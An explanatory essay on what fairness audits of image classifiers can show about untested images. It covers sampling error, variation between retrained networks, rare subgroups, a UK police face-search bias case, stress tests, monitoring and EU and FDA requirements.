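A fairness audit cannot prove that a classifier is fair on images it did not test, since a gap could always exist on those images. Passing an audit can still be evidence of fairness on them, just as doctors learn a good deal about other patients from drug trials that test only a sample. The strength of that evidence depends on how much similar classifiers differ on other images and on how unusual the images in use are.

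### What a random sample covers

An audit can support conclusions about untested images if the auditors draw their sample at random from the images that the classifier will receive. Suppose they test 1,000 ill people from each of two groups, and the classifier misses 10% in both. The 95% margin of error for the gap is

1.96 × √(2 × 0.10 × 0.90 / 1,000) = 0.026

or 2.6 percentage points, so the gap among all patients from that source is probably below 3 points. The formula contains the size of the sample but not the size of the input space, so the huge number of possible images makes no difference.

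With only 100 ill people per group, the margin of error rises to 8.3 points. An auditor who then reports "no significant gap" could be missing a gap of 8 points, so reporting the largest gap consistent with the data would be more informative.

A group average can also hide errors on a small subgroup. If the classifier missed everyone in a subgroup that makes up 2% of the ill people in group B, the group's false negative rate would rise by less than 2 points, which is within the margin of error even with 1,000 people.

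The calculation also assumes that the test images are a random sample of the images the classifier processes in actual use. Auditors often have images from only two or three hospitals, so their results apply only to patients and equipment like those at these hospitals.

### Equal test results from different classifiers

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour and colleagues (2020) tested how much classifiers can differ when their ordinary test results are nearly the same. They trained 50 versions of a ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in the random seed, a number that sets the random parts of training, such as the starting weights. They also trained 30 versions of BiT, a larger network first trained on a much bigger collection of photographs.

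The researchers then tested every version on corrupted copies of the ImageNet test images and on ObjectNet, a collection of photographs of objects in varied settings. The spread in this table is the standard deviation between versions, in percentage points:

| Test images | ResNet-50: average accuracy | ResNet-50: spread | BiT: average accuracy | BiT: spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ImageNet | 75.9% | 0.1 | 86.2% | 0.1 |
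| Pixelated | 19.7% | 2.4 | 55.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed contrast | 9.1% | 0.8 | 46.2% | 1.9 |
| Motion blur | 10.0% | 0.7 | 51.5% | 0.8 |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% | 0.3 | 72.3% | 0.2 |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% | 0.2 | 52.0% | 0.5 |

The seed made almost no difference to accuracy on ordinary images, but the spread in accuracy was more than 20 times as large on pixelated images. If the accuracies follow a bell curve, the best and worst of 50 versions would typically be about 11 points apart on pixelated images and half a point apart on ordinary ones. With 50,000 test images, sampling error would produce a spread of at most about 0.2 points, so the networks themselves differed. A version's accuracy on ordinary images poorly predicted its accuracy on corrupted ones.

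These results support the sceptic's second premise, but many of the differences are small. The corruptions were the most severe in the benchmark, and a network that is right on 20% of pixelated images would be of little use whichever seed it was trained with. On the natural photographs in ObjectNet, the spread across seeds was 0.2 points for ResNet-50 and 0.5 for BiT.

Classifiers with the same average accuracy can still disagree on many images. Two versions of ResNet-50 typically gave different labels to 16% of ordinary ImageNet images and 51% of ObjectNet images. Two medical classifiers could have the same error rate but make errors on different patients.

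D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten versions of a network that detects diabetic eye disease. The versions' AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the ordinary test set. The smaller number of photographs from the new camera type is unlikely to explain the difference (p = 0.007). Two versions had similar calibration on the four familiar camera types but markedly different calibration on the new one.

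The evidence about groups of people is weaker. Among ten versions of a classifier for skin conditions, accuracy on skin type 4 varied more than chance would explain (p = 0.03), but the variation on three other skin types was consistent with chance. If there were no real differences, at least one of four such tests would still give a result this strong about 11% of the time. The researchers call the result exploratory. These photographs also came from the ordinary test set, so an audit that compared skin types could have detected the differences.

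None of these experiments took versions with equal group gaps and then measured their gaps on images from a new source. The evidence that those gaps could differ on new images is indirect, and includes the finding that fairness corrections do not transfer reliably between hospitals. It still seems sensible to treat an audit's result as applying only to the trained version that was tested. If a developer retrains the classifier, even with the same data and method, the new version needs its own audit.

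### Combinations too rare to appear in the test

Suppose 5% of a skin clinic's patients have dark skin, 10% send phone pictures instead of visiting, and 10% have cancer. If these properties are independent, one patient in 2,000 has all three. The chance that a random test set of 1,000 images includes no such patient is

(1 − 1/2,000)^1,000 = 0.61

or 61%. The auditors would need about 6,000 images for a 95% chance of including at least one such patient. They would need about 200,000 to include 100 of them on average, which is enough for a rough estimate of the error rate.

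Failures on a rare combination can greatly raise one group's error rate while barely changing overall accuracy. Only 0.5% of the clinic's patients have both dark skin and cancer, and a tenth of them send phone pictures. If the classifier missed the cancer in every patient who sent one, its overall accuracy would fall by at most 0.05 percentage points, but its false negative rate for patients with dark skin could rise by as much as 10 points. A service with 50,000 patients a year would see 25 people with this combination.

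A classifier does not necessarily fail on a combination that the test missed. A network that relies on the appearance of the mole might do equally well on phone pictures. The arithmetic gives the chance that the test would overlook an existing problem, but not the chance that a problem exists.

### A police search tool with unequal false matches

A gap can also appear when an organisation runs software at a setting that nobody has tested for fairness. UK police identify unknown people by comparing a photograph, such as a security camera image, with about 19 million custody pictures. They make about 25,000 searches a month with software from the company Cognitec, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025). Such software compares faces instead of choosing from a list of labels, but it typically has a similarity threshold, which can create gaps between groups as a classifier's threshold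 does.

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, tested the software for the Home Office. When the person was in the database, the search returned a match more than 99% of the time. The false positive identification rate, the share of searches for people outside the database that still return somebody, differed much more between groups. The technology news site DIGIT reports this rate as 0.04% for white people, 4.0% for Asian people and 5.5% for Black people.

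The Home Office describes the problem as limited to certain circumstances, and The Guardian's *Home Office admits facial recognition tech issue with black and Asian subjects* (2025) also refers to "some settings". Trained staff and an investigating officer must check every possible match, which reduces the risk to innocent people, but these reviewers would still have to reject many more false matches for Black and Asian people. In December 2025 the Home Office said it had bought a new algorithm that could run at settings with no significant demographic variation, and that it planned operational tests for early 2026.

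This case supports the sceptic's point that results can change with conditions, but an audit measured the gap, so it is not an example of a failed audit. Measuring the gap did not require a huge sample either. With 200 searches per group at the same setting, auditors would expect about 11 false matches for Black people and probably none for white people.

Results for other software would not have been a substitute. The National Physical Laboratory (2023) had earlier tested face recognition software for two police forces, but it came from another company, NEC. The version also matters, because improvements in later versions do not help people whose photographs the police search with an old one. Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* reports that the police were using a version from 2020, and that the US National Institute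 of Standards and Technology (NIST), which began assessing demographic differences in late 2019, has recorded improvements in Cognitec's later versions.

An audit also protects people only if someone acts on it. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that the bias had been known for more than a year. Police forces had argued against a measure that addressed it because the measure produced fewer potential suspects. The data protection regulator, the ICO, learned of the bias only about a week before publishing its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025), despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

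### Stress tests

Auditors can deliberately test conditions that an ordinary sample leaves out. D'Amour and colleagues describe three kinds of stress test:

- A stratified test compares results between groups within the existing test set.
- A shifted test uses images from a new source, such as another camera, or images that someone has corrupted.
- A contrastive test changes individual images, as in the re-encoding test for compression.

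Combining these tests is especially useful for fairness because a gap between groups may appear only under certain conditions, as Yucer and colleagues found for skin types under heavy image compression.

The number of combinations grows quickly. Six skin types, five cameras and four compression levels make 120 combinations, so testing 100 ill people in each would require 12,000 images with confirmed diagnoses. Auditors could reduce this to 3,000 original photographs by compressing each one at all four levels, but every new camera requires new photographs.

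Passing one stress test may also be only weak evidence that a classifier will pass another. Among D'Amour and colleagues' networks, accuracy on one kind of corruption was only weakly related to accuracy on another.

#### Repeated tries and close variants

Newer models that answer questions about images in free text can be unreliable even on small variations of a task. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, 316 of which include an image. The questions come in groups of four, each with an original and three close variants that change details such as names or layout.

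The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. Kelly and colleagues then estimated how often a model would get all 16 answers right if it tried each of the four questions in a family four times. The average for these five models was 85.8%. If a model with 97% accuracy made its mistakes at random, the figure would be 61%, so the mistakes must be concentrated in certain questions. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers.

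The researchers selected questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary use. They also did not compare groups of people. But the results suggest that collecting one answer per image can make a model look more reliable than it is. An audit could ask several versions of each question and repeat each version, although four tries at each of four versions would mean collecting 16 answers instead of one.

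### Targeted sampling

Auditors can deliberately collect a fixed number of examples of a rare combination. At the skin clinic, 100 patients with dark skin, cancer and phone pictures would provide about as much information on that combination as a random sample of 200,000 patients. If the classifier missed none of the 100 cancers, its true miss rate for such patients would probably be below 3%. If it missed 10, the estimated miss rate would be 10%, with a margin of error of about 6 percentage points.

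A targeted sample does not have the same mix of patients as the clinic. To estimate the clinic's overall error rate, the auditors have to multiply each combination's error rate by its share of the clinic's patients and add up the results. Those shares may be uncertain if the clinic has not recorded skin type or the kind of camera.

The main difficulty is finding enough patients. A clinic that sees 50,000 patients a year would need four years to collect 100 examples of this combination. Auditors could combine several clinics, but differences between clinics might affect the results. Auditors must also think of the combination first, so targeted sampling can miss the same unsuspected problems as stress tests.

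### Monitoring after release

Monitoring uses the images the classifier actually receives, so no one has to predict which combinations will cause errors. It can also catch changes after the audit, such as a hospital's purchase of a new scanner. The drawback is that patients experience the errors before anyone detects the gap.

Missed disease is particularly hard to monitor. Suppose the classifier misses cancer in 30 of 100 ill patients in one group and 10 of 100 in another. If the clinic biopsies only the patients whom the classifier labels ill, it will confirm 70 cancers in the first group and 90 in the second, but it will have no record of the ones the classifier missed. A different hospital may diagnose some of those months later.

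The clinic could reduce this problem by asking doctors to examine a random sample of the patients labelled healthy. This would take doctors' time, and the clinic would still need to monitor small groups for a long time. If the classifier missed 30% of the cancers in the rare combination above, it would make only seven or eight such errors a year among 50,000 patients.

### Predicting accuracy without labels

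Because correct labels are expensive, researchers have developed ways to predict a classifier's accuracy on new images without them. One method, average thresholded confidence (ATC), uses labelled images to choose a confidence threshold such that the share of answers above it matches the share that are correct. Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 images correctly, and 900 of its answers have a confidence above 70%. The threshold is then 70%. If 780 of its answers on 1,000 images from a new camera exceed that threshold, the predicted accuracy on that camera is 78%. Other methods check whether several networks agree, or whether small changes to an image alter the answer.

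Yu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ODP-Bench*, tested ten such methods with 1,444 trained models and 29 datasets. Most methods did well on synthetic corruptions but generally failed on natural changes, such as new backgrounds, camera locations and demographics. In CelebA, for example, the test portraits mostly show blond men, who are rare in the training set. Earlier studies had relied heavily on synthetic corruptions, which probably made these methods look more useful than they are.

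Shortcuts are one likely reason for such failures. If a classifier is confidently wrong about many members of a group, its confidence will still exceed the threshold on most of that group's images, and ATC will predict high accuracy. Many of the methods also produce a score that can only rank models or datasets. A prediction of overall accuracy does not separate missed disease from false alarms.

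These methods are practical to run continuously if the operator has recorded people's groups. A sudden fall in one group's score could be a good reason to collect labels for that group, but a steady score would be weak evidence that the classifier is still fair.

### What European and American regulators ask for

The European Union's AI Act sets requirements for uses of AI that it classes as high-risk, including remote biometric identification and many medical devices. *Article 10* of the Act requires training and test data to be "sufficiently representative" for the system's intended purpose, including the groups of people on whom operators will use it. The data must also reflect the setting in which the system will be used, such as its geography. Developers must check the data for biases that could harm people's health or lead to illegal discrimination, and identify any gaps that prevent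 compliance.

The European Commission's *Article 15* requires a system to be appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life. It must be "as resilient as possible" to errors and faults in the system or its environment. Its instructions must state its accuracy. Where appropriate, developers must also guard against adversarial examples.

Neither article applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved their start date to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. Systems on the market before their start date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

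The regulation also lets developers process sensitive personal data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This could help auditors who would otherwise not know which groups people belong to. Developers of high-risk systems must maintain a plan for monitoring them after release. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for these plans by 2 September 2027, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*.

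The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommends more specific tests in its January 2025 draft guidance on AI in medical devices. It generally considers it appropriate to analyse performance by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease severity, location and equipment. It also recommends that manufacturers report confidence intervals and, where applicable, repeat the group comparisons at each threshold the device offers. The police case suggests why comparing groups at each threshold matters.

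The FDA also recommends that test data generally come from different sites than the training data, and gives three geographically diverse American sites as an example. It recommends that manufacturers disclose known limitations, such as having few training images of a rare form of a disease. The draft guidance is not binding. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that finalising it is one of the agency's top priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

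The two EU articles and the FDA draft do not explicitly require tests on images outside the expected inputs. Article 10 refers to the system's intended purpose, and the FDA draft to its intended use. Either can cover images unlike the training data, such as chest X-rays from a new hospital, but would not normally cover a knee X-ray sent to lung software. Article 15 comes closest to covering the knee X-ray, since a misfiled X-ray is arguably an error in the system's environment. But it prescribes no particular test and allows both technical and organisational measures, so a developer might add a detector that rejects knee X-rays or argue that instructing staff to check the body part is enough.
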